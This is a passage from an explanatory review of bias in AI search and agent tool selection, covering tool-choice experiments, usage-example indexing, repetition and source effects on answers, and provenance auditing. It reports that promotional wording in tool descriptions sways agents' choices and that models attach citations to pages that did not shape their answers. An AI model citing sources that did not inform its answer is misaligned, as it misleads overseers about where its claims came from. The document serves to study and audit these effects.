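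The 15% figure applies when the search results stay fixed, but live searches vary much more. When Chen and Koudas ran the same questions twice on one day, ChatGPT's two sets of search queries had a Jaccard overlap of 2.7%, and the pages it cited had an overlap of 15%. Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, repeatedly sampled three search platforms and found that many apparent differences between domains were within the range of variation between runs. *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (2026) points out that a test with one answer per question on each occasion can't show how large this variation is.

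Citations also drift over time. Chen and Koudas measured how ChatGPT's citation counts varied between pages of the same website, and compared this variation across two-week periods. After two weeks, 40% of it remained, and after ten weeks only 14% did. An auditor who tests real names one month and invented names the next could mistake this drift for an effect of the names. Alternating between real and invented names on the same days avoids this problem.

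## Checking whether an agent favours certain tools

An agent often has several tools that do the same job, such as two services that search for hotels. It usually chooses between them in two steps. A retriever compares the request with each tool's documentation and passes on a shortlist of the closest matches. The language model then reads each shortlisted tool's name, description and parameters (the inputs it accepts) and calls one.

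Agents need the shortlist because tool definitions are long. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites an example from Anthropic in which 58 tools took up about 55,000 tokens. Shorter lists can also help an agent choose the right tool. In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right tool 93.1% of the time from lists whose length varied with the request, compared with 87.1% when it always saw five.

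Shortlisting and choosing can both favour the same tools because both depend on the tool's description, and the two advantages multiply. Suppose hotel tools A and B are equally good. Over 100 requests, A reaches the shortlist every time and B reaches it 50 times. When both are on the list, the model chooses A 60% of the time. A then gets 50 + 30 = 80 calls and B gets 20. An auditor can't tell from the call log alone which step to fix, and also needs each shortlist and its order.

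### Five tools for the same task

Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BIASBUSTERS*, studied the second step. They took tools from RapidAPI, a marketplace for online services, and formed ten groups of five, each group for a single task such as translation or weather forecasting. Each group had 100 requests that any of its five tools could answer. They gave each of seven models every request five times, rotating the list of tools so that each tool came first once.

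Their measure of bias is the total variation distance from an even split:

bias = ½ Σ |Pᵢ − 1/K|

Here Pᵢ is the share of calls that go to tool i, and K is the number of tools. With shares of 60%, 10%, 10%, 10% and 10%, the first tool is 0.4 above the even share of 0.2, and the other four are each 0.1 below it. The differences add up to 0.8, and half of that is 0.4, so 40% of the calls would have to move to another tool to make the split even. The maximum for five tools is 0.8, which occurs when one tool gets every call. With 500 independent choices, chance alone would produce about 0.04.

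The same formula, applied to places in the list instead of tools, gives the position bias.

| Model | Tool bias | Position bias |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 |

Blankenstein and colleagues also average the figures for tool bias and position bias, which makes the bias look milder than it is. A model that always called the same tool would have a tool bias of 0.8 and a position bias of 0, and one that always called the first tool would have the reverse. Both would average 0.4, barely above GPT-4.1 mini's 0.377. The separate figures are also more useful, because shuffling the list stops any one tool from benefiting from its position but doesn't remove a preference for the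 tool itself.

Five of the seven models tended to favour the same tools. If that pattern holds elsewhere, switching to another company's model may not spread the calls more evenly.

The study doesn't show that models favour *popular* tools, because it didn't measure how many people use each one. Its closest proxy was age, and the models chose older tools slightly less often, though the difference could be due to chance. It also had no data on speed, accuracy or price, so the favoured tools may have been better or worse than the others.

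### Descriptions, names and training

The best predictor of a tool's share was how closely its description matched the requests, with correlations of up to 0.41. Seven features, including description length and promotional wording, together explained only 14% to 39% of the variation between tools.

The researchers then altered the text that Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 saw, and measured how much the tools' shares of calls changed. Scrambling all descriptions, including those of the parameters, shifted Gemini's shares by 0.45 on the total variation scale. Swapping the descriptions of the most-chosen and least-chosen tools shifted them by 0.34. Changes to names had smaller and less consistent effects. Scrambling the descriptions also moved Gemini's calls further from an even split.

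To test the effect of training, researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on a further 3.5 million tokens of text about one language-identification tool. The tool's share of calls rose from 0.6% to 12.2% after a third of the training and 12.8% by the end. This suggests that well-known tools could be chosen more often because they appear in more training text. But the tool's share was still below the 20% it would have had if calls were split evenly, and the experiment did not include a comparison model trained on neutral text.

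### Tests on newer models

Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, tested five models in August and September 2026, including GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The researchers offered the models tools that could all do the job and differed in only one metadata field.

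When two tools for placing orders differed only in the name of the tool or its server, every model still called the one listed first in 92% to 100% of trials.

Parameters had the largest and most consistent effect. Changing the name of an email tool's "to" field to "recipient_id" cut the tool's share to between 1% and 10%, while changing the field's name to "receiver" left the share at 35% to 51%. Li and colleagues suggest that "recipient_id" implies an identifier instead of an email address. Parameters had mattered least in the BiasBusters experiments, but those experiments scrambled only the parameters' descriptions, not their names or structure.

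A clear requirement can override these habits. When the user asked to copy in another person and only one tool allowed it, all five models chose that tool every time, even when it came second. But when that tool also used the name "recipient_id", three of the models chose it in only 53% to 67% of trials, because the name led them to choose a tool that couldn't do what the user asked.

Tool providers write their own descriptions, so they can include unverified claims. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) reports that describing a tool as popular with developers raised its share by 18 percentage points with GPT-5.4-nano and 16 with GPT-5.4-mini. On subjects held back for a final check, this effect was not significant after correction for multiple tests, although several kinds of praise together still had an effect. Wang recommends that tool directories list capabilities in fixed fields, hide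 sales text from agents and shuffle the order of tools.

The direction of position bias can depend on the test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first of two neutrally described tools in only 21% of Wang's trials, but in the other study it always chose the first order-placing tool unless the parameters differed. An auditor should therefore measure position bias with the system's own prompts and tools.

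Neither study compared a famous provider with an unknown one, so it is unclear whether models favour tools from famous providers as they favour familiar product brands. An auditor could test this by swapping provider names, as in the product-page tests described earlier.

### Filtering, then choosing at random

Blankenstein and colleagues propose using a small model, Qwen3-14B, to list the tools that can do the job, and then picking one of them at random. For GPT-4.1 mini, this reduced tool bias from 0.338 to 0.108 and position bias from 0.422 to 0.079.

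The filter was checked on 1,000 requests, each with eight candidate tools, two to five of them suitable. Of the tools it kept, 99.6% were suitable, but it missed 11% of the suitable ones.

The filter can bring the bias back by dropping suitable tools. When exactly two tools were suitable, it kept both for 54% of requests and only one for 46%. If it always dropped the same tool, the other would get 73% of the calls (half of the 54%, plus the 46%). An operator should therefore count how often the filter drops each tool, as well as how often it is right overall.

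### Adding past requests to the index

The retrieval step can favour tools that agents have already used. Some systems store past requests along with the tool that handled each one, and add these usage examples to the index. *Folding Pooled Usage Examples into the Tool Index* (Chakraborty, October 2026) tested how this affects tools with no examples.

The tests covered the tool catalogues StableToolBench (3,180 tools), ToolRet (26,423) and TOUCAN (2,159). In each catalogue, some tools were set aside and had documentation but no usage examples. The tests measured the share of requests for which a correct tool ranked in the top five.

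Adding each example as an extra entry, which Chakraborty calls folding, cut this share for the unused tools from 73.3% to 40.0% on StableToolBench and from 48.6% to 20.3% on TOUCAN. On ToolRet the share fell only from 30.6% to 29.0%, possibly because few tools there had examples.

This happens partly because of how tools are ranked. A tool's rank depends on its best-matching entry, so each example gives a used tool another chance to match the request. An unused tool has only its documentation, and new entries for other tools can only lower its rank.

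The examples don't have to be about the right tool to harm the unused tools. When Chakraborty replaced them with text of the same length, mostly from other tools' examples, the unused tools did about as badly. Replacing them with other tools' documentation did much less harm. Text written as a request may match new requests better than documentation does. But the examples and the test requests came from the same sources, so a shared writing style could also explain the difference.

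### Ways to combine the evidence

Several rules use the examples without letting each one compete as a separate entry. A router keeps two indexes and reserves some of the five places for tools found through examples. Rank fusion combines a tool's rank in a list based on documentation with its rank in a list based on examples. In the additive version, a tool without examples gets no points from the second list, while the renormalised version scores it on its documentation alone.

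Chakraborty's own rule, ZoE, uses scores instead of ranks:

score = (1 − w) z(documentation) + w z(examples)

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which a match exceeds the average for that request, and w is the weight given to examples. A tool without examples gets z(documentation). With w = 0.5, a used tool with a documentation score of 1.0 and an example score of 2.0 gets 1.5, and ranks below an unused tool with a documentation score of 1.8. With an example score of 3.0, the used tool would get 2.0 and rank above the unused one. ZoE therefore reduces the disadvantage for unused tools but doesn't guarantee them a place in the results.

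The table shows the percentage of requests for which a correct tool reached the top five. The first figure in each cell is for the unused tools and the second for the others.

| Rule | StableToolBench | ToolRet | TOUCAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation only | 73.3 / 65.8 | 30.6 / 33.1 | 48.6 / 32.3 |
| Folding | 40.0 / 80.1 | 29.0 / 37.4 | 20.3 / 61.2 |
| Router | 68.3 / 82.6 | 26.7 / 38.6 | 41.9 / 58.0 |
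| Additive rank fusion | 62.7 / 74.3 | 29.2 / 35.0 | 34.6 / 53.2 |
| Renormalised rank fusion | 77.8 / 76.7 | 29.7 / 36.1 | 47.8 / 52.5 |
| ZoE | 78.5 / 80.5 | 29.4 / 36.3 | 50.6 / 48.8 |

The two versions of rank fusion show that the handling of missing examples matters most. Unused tools drop many places if missing examples count as a score of zero, but almost none if the missing evidence is ignored. ZoE isn't clearly better than renormalised rank fusion, and on TOUCAN used tools benefit less from it than from folding. With a second embedding model, ZoE's gain for used tools on TOUCAN was only 1.3 points, which could be due to chance.

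These figures may overstate the harm to users, because they count only the tools that the benchmark marks as correct. In *Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split the requests in a related benchmark into single steps and used language models to search for equivalent tools, finding one for 67.9% of the steps. So when folding pushes out an unused tool, the user may still get a used one that works, but the unused tool's provider loses the call either way.

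Benchmarks that accept only one tool as correct can also create bias, because a retriever trained on them learns to treat equivalent tools as wrong. Zhu and colleagues found that 30% to 47% of the measured gain from training retrievers for tool search disappeared when equivalent tools also counted as correct.

### Has anyone observed a feedback loop?

Folding could create a feedback loop. A tool with examples reaches more shortlists, so agents call it more often and record more examples, which help it reach still more shortlists. A new tool would struggle to get its first example. On StableToolBench, folding made unused tools about 45% less likely to reach the top five, so agents would probably make fewer first calls to them.

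Researchers have observed only the first step of this loop. Chakraborty added a fixed set of examples once and measured retrieval. The agents were simulated, no language model chose a tool, and no new calls were added to the index. The extra-training experiment with Qwen3-8B likewise tested only one step of a slower loop, in which using a tool leads to more writing about it, and that writing leads to more training text.

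A loop might also level off. On StableToolBench, adding one example to each used tool's documentation cut the unused tools' success to 42.9%, and adding all the examples cut it only to 42.4%. The main gap may therefore be between tools with some history and tools with none. This would be more a barrier to new tools than an advantage that keeps growing.

An operator could test for a feedback loop by running two copies of the system on the same stream of requests and letting only one add new examples after each round. If the leading tools' share rose round after round only in that copy, the new examples would be contributing to the concentration.

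### What download counts show

Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, took a census of 177,436 public MCP tools on 19,388 servers, created between November 2024 and February 2026. Download data was available for 3,854 servers, from the software package registries NPM and PyPI. The top 1% of servers had 79.3% of the downloads on NPM and 42.9% on PyPI. Servers published by registered companies supplied about 5% of all tools but had 45 million of the 78 million downloads.

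Download counts measure installations, and one installation can lead to thousands of calls or none. Setting up a new virtual machine can also count as another download of the same server. The counts leave out servers that run remotely, copies from private mirrors, and the ready-made connectors in chatbots. Stein warns that the counts may mostly show what developers are trying out.

The figures also don't show that language models favour popular tools. Someone usually decides which servers to install before the model chooses anything. *From Language to Action* (2026) reports that this decision often depends on manual search or prior knowledge, which favours well-known servers. The leading servers also do different jobs, and one that controls a web browser is useful for far more tasks than one that searches for hotels in one city. An audit of bias needs to use logs of actual calls and compare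 tools that can do the same job.

### When the established tool is the right choice

A preference for an established tool can be sensible. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *MCP-38* that MCP doesn't require servers to prove their identity or show that nobody has altered their content. A server can also change its behaviour after someone has checked it. A known publisher and a record of fixing problems quickly are therefore useful evidence, especially for tools that can send money or delete files. According to Stein, tools that act on their surroundings, rather than just read or analyse data, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the census period.

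But popularity is weak evidence of safety. Shen and colleagues describe a serious flaw in the MCP package mcp-remote that affected hundreds of thousands of developer environments. Wide use may help people find such flaws sooner, but it also exposes more users to each one. An operator should instead look at the publisher's identity, the update history and the results of security checks, and pin the version that passed them. Items planted in an index are a separate risk, because a tool can match many requests without being well known or safe.

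Random choice is a mistake when the tools differ in ways that matter to the user. If one tool fails on 1% of requests and another on 9%, choosing evenly between them gives a failure rate of 5%, five times the better tool's rate. The filter proposed by Blankenstein and colleagues checks only whether a tool can do the task, so the operator would need to add requirements for reliability, cost, privacy and security.

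Switching tools partway through a task can also break the task. If one service creates a booking, another can't cancel it using the first one's booking number. When Zhu and colleagues looked for equivalent combinations of tools, they rejected those that passed such an identifier from one platform to another. A random choice of tool should therefore apply to the whole task and be recorded so that someone can repeat the run.

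Duplicate listings are another problem. If a provider lists the same service nine times and its only rival has one listing, choosing evenly among the listings gives the first provider 90% of the calls. Choosing a provider first and then one of that provider's tools avoids this, as long as the operator can tell which provider owns each tool.

An operator can give new tools a chance by sending most requests to the tool with the best measured record and a small share, perhaps 5%, to newer tools that have passed the same security checks. Requests that only read public information, such as hotel opening hours, are the safest to start with, because the agent can repeat a failed call with the established tool.

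## Measuring the effect on correct answers

A system can take most of its answers from a few famous sources and still be right. But suppose the Graz disability association's list shows that a guesthouse has no step-free room, while a well-known booking site wrongly lists one. The booking site's popularity could then cause a wrong answer in three ways:

- Pages from popular sites fill the search results, so the association's list never reaches the language model.
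- The model reads both pages and repeats the booking site's claim because of the site's name.
- Five travel sites have copied the booking site's entry, and the model counts them as five confirmations.

Better retrieval prevents only the crowding out. It can't stop a model from choosing the wrong page or miscounting copies.

### When the right page is missing

A missing page matters less if the model can answer correctly without it. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) tested this with PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions built from Wikidata facts. It measured each subject's popularity by Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, GPT-3 answered 19% correctly without retrieval. A much smaller model, with 6 billion parameters, answered about 15% correctly, so size helped little with obscure subjects.

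Giving GPT-3 the top retrieved passage changed its answer from wrong to right on 17% of all questions and from right to wrong on another 10%. The passage contained the right answer in 88% of the cases where GPT-3's answer became right, but in only 14% of those where it became wrong.

Newer models store far more facts, but popularity still affects whether they can recall them. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the words that preceded it in the original text. They counted it as recalled if the model could also answer ordinary questions about it, in two wordings and in both directions.

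Gemini 3 Pro stored 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth. It recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the most-viewed pages and 63.3% of those from the least-viewed. Letting the model reason before answering narrowed this recall gap from about 21 points to 12.5.

Memory is therefore weakest for the same obscure subjects that some retrievers tend to miss. In the earlier example, the retriever finds the right page for 90% of famous hotels and 60% of obscure ones. Suppose the model also knows the answer from memory for 85% of the famous hotels and 63% of the obscure ones. If the right page always gives a right answer and the two kinds of failure are independent, the system gets 10% × 15% = 1.5% of the famous hotels wrong and 40% × 37% = 14.8% of the obscure ones. The system is then about ten times as likely to be wrong about an obscure hotel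 as about a famous one, although the retriever is only four times as likely to miss its page.

*MExAS* (2026) checks whether an agent ever saw the right page by searching the log of what the agent's tools returned. On most tasks, as the collection grew, agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding system, had never seen the relevant documents for a larger share of the answers they missed. Crowding could explain this, but so could the extra time it takes to search a larger collection.

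### When the source decides between two claims

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how sources affect the choice between conflicting claims. They gave 13 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, two tables that disagreed on one detail, such as a person's nationality. Each table named an invented government agency, newspaper, private person or social media user as its source. The people and places in the tables were invented too, so the models couldn't know the answer from training. The test had 7,440 conflicts, each shown in both orders.

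The researchers measured how much the sources changed the probability of an answer:

preference = P(answer A with sources named) − P(answer A with no sources named)

If naming the sources raises the probability of answer A from 50% to 60%, the preference for A's source is 10 points.

Of the 13 models, 11 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual, and government ranked first overall, with newspapers second. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. These last two preferences are direct evidence that popularity itself can influence which claim a model accepts.

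Having any named source can matter more than which source it is. With Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, a table attributed to a government source had an advantage of 29.6 points over a table with no source, but only 3.4 points over one attributed to a social media user.

When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", nine of the models gave it an average probability of about 12% or less, although nothing in the prompt could settle the conflict.

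Neither table was true, so these results measure preferences rather than errors. The shopping and hotel tests by Song and colleagues come closer to measuring harm, because agents often chose a worse match from a favoured site. However, the favoured sites were not always popular.

### When reputation is good evidence

A system that can't check a claim itself has good reason to consider who made it. Suppose two sources disagree on a yes-or-no question with even prior odds. One is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, and their errors are independent. The chance that only the better source is right is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and the chance that only the weaker one is right is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. The better source is therefore right in 0.36/(0.36 + 0.06), or 86%, of their disagreements.

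If the sources were right 75% and 70% of the time, the better one would be right in only 56% of their disagreements. Following it would still be the best guess, but the answer should mention the conflict.

These calculations need a track record on the subject in question, and popularity is a poor substitute. A booking site could be very reliable about prices but unreliable about which rooms are step-free. Schuster and colleagues think trusting institutions is generally good, but note that lobbying can influence them and that people from marginalised groups can sometimes be more credible than the institutional view.

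Models vary widely in how much they use a source's track record, even when they recognise which source has the better one. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) showed 13 models two disagreeing sources and how often each had been right before. Grok 4.3, GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Sol all identified the source with the better record every time. Yet swapping the records changed GPT-5.4's answers by only 6 percentage points, compared with 73 for Grok 4.3 and 100 for GPT-6 Sol. When the prompt included a trusted check of the fact, all three answered correctly at least 98% of the time.

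### Five sources, or one source copied five times

Agreement between sources is strong evidence only if they could have made different mistakes. For a yes-or-no question, n agreeing independent sources that are each right with probability r change the odds as follows:

odds after = odds before × (r / (1 − r))ⁿ

Suppose a claim starts at even odds and five independent sources, each right 70% of the time, all support it. The odds become (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, which is 98.6% confidence. If four of the sources copied the fifth, they add no evidence, and the confidence should be 70%. A system that counts the copies as independent would calculate a 1.4% chance of error when the actual chance is 30%.

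Many reports fall between these extremes, such as two newspaper articles based on separate conversations with the same hotel manager. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much evidence such reports provide. In their example, three reports from one source agree, and each is right 65% of the time. The correlation in the table measures how strongly the reports tend to be right or wrong together. The last column shows the confidence that results from applying the weights to even odds.

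| Correlation between the reports | Worth in independent reports | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 86.5% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74.1% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 68.8% |
| 1 (copies) | 1.00 | 65.0% |

Shao and colleagues then told models which reports shared a source and how strongly the reports depended on it. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave the reports almost exactly the right weights. Claude Haiku 5.5 counted three copies as 2.9 independent reports.

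Telling Haiku to count each source once made its answers more accurate when the reports were copies. But when the reports were independent, the same instruction raised the root-mean-square error of the probabilities given by Opus and GPT-6.1 Sol from nearly zero to about 21 percentage points. Operators should therefore apply such a rule only to real copies. On the open web, nobody tells the model how sources depend on one another, so a model that does the arithmetic well in this test may still miss copying.

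### How repetition changes answers

In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles published between 2017 and 2019 had near-copies from other outlets. They then showed four models false claims about invented people. The table gives the share of claims that each model accepted as true.

| | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three copies, with a note that they share one source |
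|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 44% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 50% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 0% |

Three copies had a large effect on the two smaller models, and the note did little to reduce it. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly everything after one report. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently acted on the note. All four models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, since they had no other evidence.

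Schuster and colleagues found that repetition could also overturn a preference for government sources. They showed models a table from a government agency once and a conflicting table from a single social media user twice. This shifted the models' preferences by an average of 30 points, and all 13 then favoured the repeated claim. Repeating the text mattered far more than adding a source. Attributing the two identical tables to different users shifted preferences by 34 points, but showing the table once with both users' names above it shifted them by only 6, and the government source kept its lead.

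The number of outlets mattered more in the tests by Metales and colleagues. Llama 3.2 accepted none of the false claims when all three copies came from one outlet, but 71% when each came from a different outlet. One difference is that these models judged a single claim, whereas those in the other study chose between two conflicting ones.

A model can recognize that two reports share an origin and still count them as independent evidence. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on papers from medical trials. In three sets of papers, the model always identified which of two new papers came from an independent trial. But when it weighed the evidence in a separate task, it always counted a second paper from the same trial as independent confirmation. On two later sets, it made this mistake in four of five attempts, but never after the researchers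 labelled each paper with its trial and told the model to group the evidence by trial.

### Reducing the effect of repetition

Schuster and colleagues first tried prompting the models to assess each source's credibility and ignore simple repetition. This weakened the effect but usually didn't restore the original preferences.

The researchers then trained a copy of Gemma 3 4B on prompts in which one table appeared twice, teaching it to give the same probabilities that the original model gave without the repetition. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training cut the effect of repeating a table with no source from 45.9 points to 9.6. The model kept most of its preference for government sources over no source, which fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points. The method also worked on kinds of sources that were not in the training data, but the researchers tested it on only one small model and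 with identical tables.

Another approach is to remove copies before they reach the model. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into real news articles and gave phi4 only one report from each group of copies. This reduced the share of false claims it accepted, which had been between 57% and 67%, to 9% for direct copies, 14% for rewritten ones and 34% for rewrites with invented details. The share of true claims it accepted also fell, by 2.4 percentage points.

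Finding the copies is the hard part. Text matching found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that language models had rewritten. A second check, for new names in the later report, caught most of these rewrites but only 17% of ordinary reports derived from the same source.

### Early and repeated evidence in research agents

Research agents run many searches, so what they find first can affect what they look for next. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* using DeepHalluBench, a set of 100 questions chosen because they tend to produce unsupported claims. The six agents they tested used far fewer of the passages they found late in their research, even when the later pages were more relevant. The agents may have given too much weight to early evidence, but they may also have needed less new material by then.

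Zhan and colleagues also conclude that agents prefer repeated evidence. They grouped the retrieved passages by meaning. Among the most relevant quarter of the groups, the agents ignored 83.6% of the small groups and 74.4% of the large ones.

That comparison alone is weak evidence of a preference, because a group counted as used if the agent used any passage in it. An agent with a 5% chance of using each passage, regardless of repetition, would ignore 86% of groups of three passages and 74% of groups of six. A fairer test would compare how often agents use individual passages from small and large groups.

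In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the documents an agent read with the whole pool it could have read. They scored each document from −1 (against a claim) to 1 (for it). If six of ten documents score 1 and four score −1, the pool's average is 0.2. If an agent reads only three supporting documents, their average is 1, so its evidence is skewed toward the claim even if it cites all three accurately.

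One study tested a public research agent on 36 debate topics, listing either the supporting or the opposing documents first. Changing the order shifted the average score by 0.58 for the first two documents the agent read. In 49% of runs, those two documents had a different overall stance from the full pool, counting neutral as a stance.

The researchers also developed a correction, CESS. It predicts every document's score before the search, then adjusts the average for the prediction errors in the documents the agent reads. Documents that the agent was unlikely to choose count for more. CESS reduced the share of wrong directions to 31%, but the predictions alone achieved 33%, so the adjustment made little difference. CESS also requires the probability that the agent would choose each document, which users of commercial agents can't see.

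These results show that the order of documents can change which evidence an agent reads. They don't show that popular pages cause the same problem, because the researchers arranged the documents by viewpoint. The scores also measure which side the evidence supports, not whether the agent's final report is true.

### Links with direct evidence and links that are inferred

In three cases, changing only the input changed the answer. A misleading passage turned right answers wrong, a more popular source had an advantage when sources conflicted, and repeated text made false claims more convincing. Better retrieval also seems to help, since CatRAG found more of the needed passages and gave somewhat more correct answers.

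The full causal path from relying on a few popular sources to giving more wrong answers is still an inference. Showing it directly would require reducing that reliance in a working system and counting the errors before and after. Amani and colleagues found that claims without a supporting page scored lower for factuality, but they didn't compare popular sites with obscure ones.

Models may be especially likely to adopt errors that are common on the web. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models adopt a source's mistake more often when they already find that wrong answer plausible. A widely copied mistake may have appeared in the training data as well as in the search results, which would make it plausible to the model before it searches. This explanation is reasonable but needs testing on errors whose frequency in the training data is known.

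### A source-removal test

An operator can test the whole chain by removing the dominant source and checking whether the answers improve.

1. Collect questions whose answers people can verify without the search system, and sort them into popularity bands, as in the test for retrievers.
2. Save the search results for each question and find the source with the most citations across the whole set.
3. Generate answers from the saved results, then again after replacing the dominant source with the next result. As a control, remove a different source of similar rank and relevance.
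4. Generate several answers under each condition. Sharma and Suchdev (2026), in *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, ran each prompt six times per agent.
5. Score whether each answer is correct, and separately whether the model received good evidence for it.

*SEEDS* (2026) scores the evidence quickly by checking whether any page contains the correct answer. This works for an unusual name but not for "yes" or a common year, which could appear by chance. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) counts independent sources by grouping them by "evidence root", the place their support ultimately comes from. Five travel sites that copied one entry share a root, while two reporters who each visited the hotel have separate ones.

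Separate scores help to locate the fault:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model received the right page | The system probably worked | The model misread the page, or preferred a famous or repeated claim |
| Model did not receive the right page | The model remembered or guessed | The search missed the page, or other pages crowded it out |

Suppose removing the booking site for 300 questions about obscure hotels corrects 40 wrong answers and makes 18 correct answers wrong. Accuracy rises by 22/300, or 7.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5 points. If removing the control source changes accuracy by only one point, the booking site was probably reducing accuracy on these questions. It might still improve answers about famous hotels, in which case removing it for every question would be a mistake.

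Replacing the source instead of removing it can show why it matters. The name swap described earlier tests the effect of the name. Adding copies of a false page under different names tests whether the model treats repetition as agreement between independent sources.

Saved results don't show how a source affects later searches. In the test by Xiao and colleagues, both runs in each pair began with the same query, but by the fourth search the queries differed in 64% of pairs. An operator should also block the dominant source during live searches, because an agent that never sees the booking site may search for the association's list instead.

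## Making the source trail auditable

An operator can run the source-removal test only with a saved record of what the system retrieved. Anyone who has to explain a wrong answer needs the same record. For the claim that a guesthouse in Graz has a step-free room, a full provenance trail has six parts:

| Record | What an overseer can check with it |
|---|---|
| The queries the agent wrote | Whether they added a brand the user never mentioned |
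| The results of each query, in order | Whether the disability association's list was available |
| The pages the agent opened, with their text | What the model could have used |
| The citations in the answer | Which pages the answer credits |
| The passage that supports each claim | Whether the page really backs the claim |
| Where each page got its information | Whether pages that agree are independent |

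Readers normally see only the citations, although some claims rest on pages that the answer never cites.

### Pages visited but not credited

*The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared citations with search logs for 13,929 answers from March and April 2025 on LMArena, a site where two models answer the same user's question. The last row of the table is an estimate for a current-affairs question with five search results.

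| | GPT-4o | Gemini | Perplexity's Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with no page visit in the log | 24% | 34% | 2% |
| Answers with no citation | 25% | 92% | 11% |
| Median pages visited | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Median pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Estimated pages visited but not cited | 0.18 | 3.04 | 3.12 |

GPT-4o's tiny gap probably reflects an incomplete log. Strauss and colleagues suspect OpenAI disclosed little beyond the pages the answer cited. They also found that 7% of GPT-4o's citations were missing from its log, though the model may have generated some of those addresses from memory. An overseer should therefore be suspicious of a log that lists only cited pages.

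The gap doesn't measure how many uncited pages influenced the answers, because the researchers treated every logged page as relevant. The models are also old, so the figures are weak evidence about current products.

To make such comparisons reliable, Strauss and colleagues propose a standard search trace. Each retrieved page would carry a fixed identifier and a relevance score through to the final answer. Outsiders could then list the pages a model received and check whether it did not use highly relevant ones. Existing logging tools can record this. The identifier could be a hash, a short code computed from the page's address or its text. Only a hash of the text would reveal a later edit to the page, and finding out what changed would require a saved copy.

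### Support and influence

A page can support a claim without having influenced it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected the statement. A model may answer from its training data that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then cite a page that supports the answer. That citation is correct but unfaithful, which the paper calls post-rationalisation. The distinction matters because correcting a wrong page won't change an answer that came from somewhere else.

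One study tested Command R+, a model built for RAG, by copying a few words of its answer into another passage and asking again. The model then cited the altered passage in 57% of cases if it had retrieved but not cited that passage the first time, and in 12% of cases if the passage was random.

The 57% measures how often copied words attract a citation in one model, counting only cases in which the model repeated those words. Readers can easily misread it as the share of all citations that are unfaithful.

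Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and counted every case. In one example, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited the article about him. The researchers then added four words of its answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the right article was still available. This happened for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions about Wikipedia and 2.9% on a set about web pages. Three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers were no more faithful.

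Khan and Bhuyan also show why such tests need an unedited control. When they altered passages that the model already cited for another sentence, 79% to 90% of the answers cited those passages somewhere. Without any alteration the figure was 100%, so the high rates are not evidence of a large effect.

A moved citation shows that the model matches words when it cites, but its answer could still have come from the original page. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly where answers come from. They replaced a fact, usually a date, with a false one in every retrieved passage. If the model still gave the original fact, they counted the claim as coming from memory. They counted 1.2% of claims this way for the smallest of six models and 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. The four larger models attached a citation to between 89% and 100% of these remembered claims.

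The share of claims that came from memory depended on how far the researchers moved the dates. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% with shifts of two to five years and 16.3% with shifts of 120 to 200 years. A model that answers from memory may have read the passage and rejected its date as absurd, which is different from ignoring the passage.

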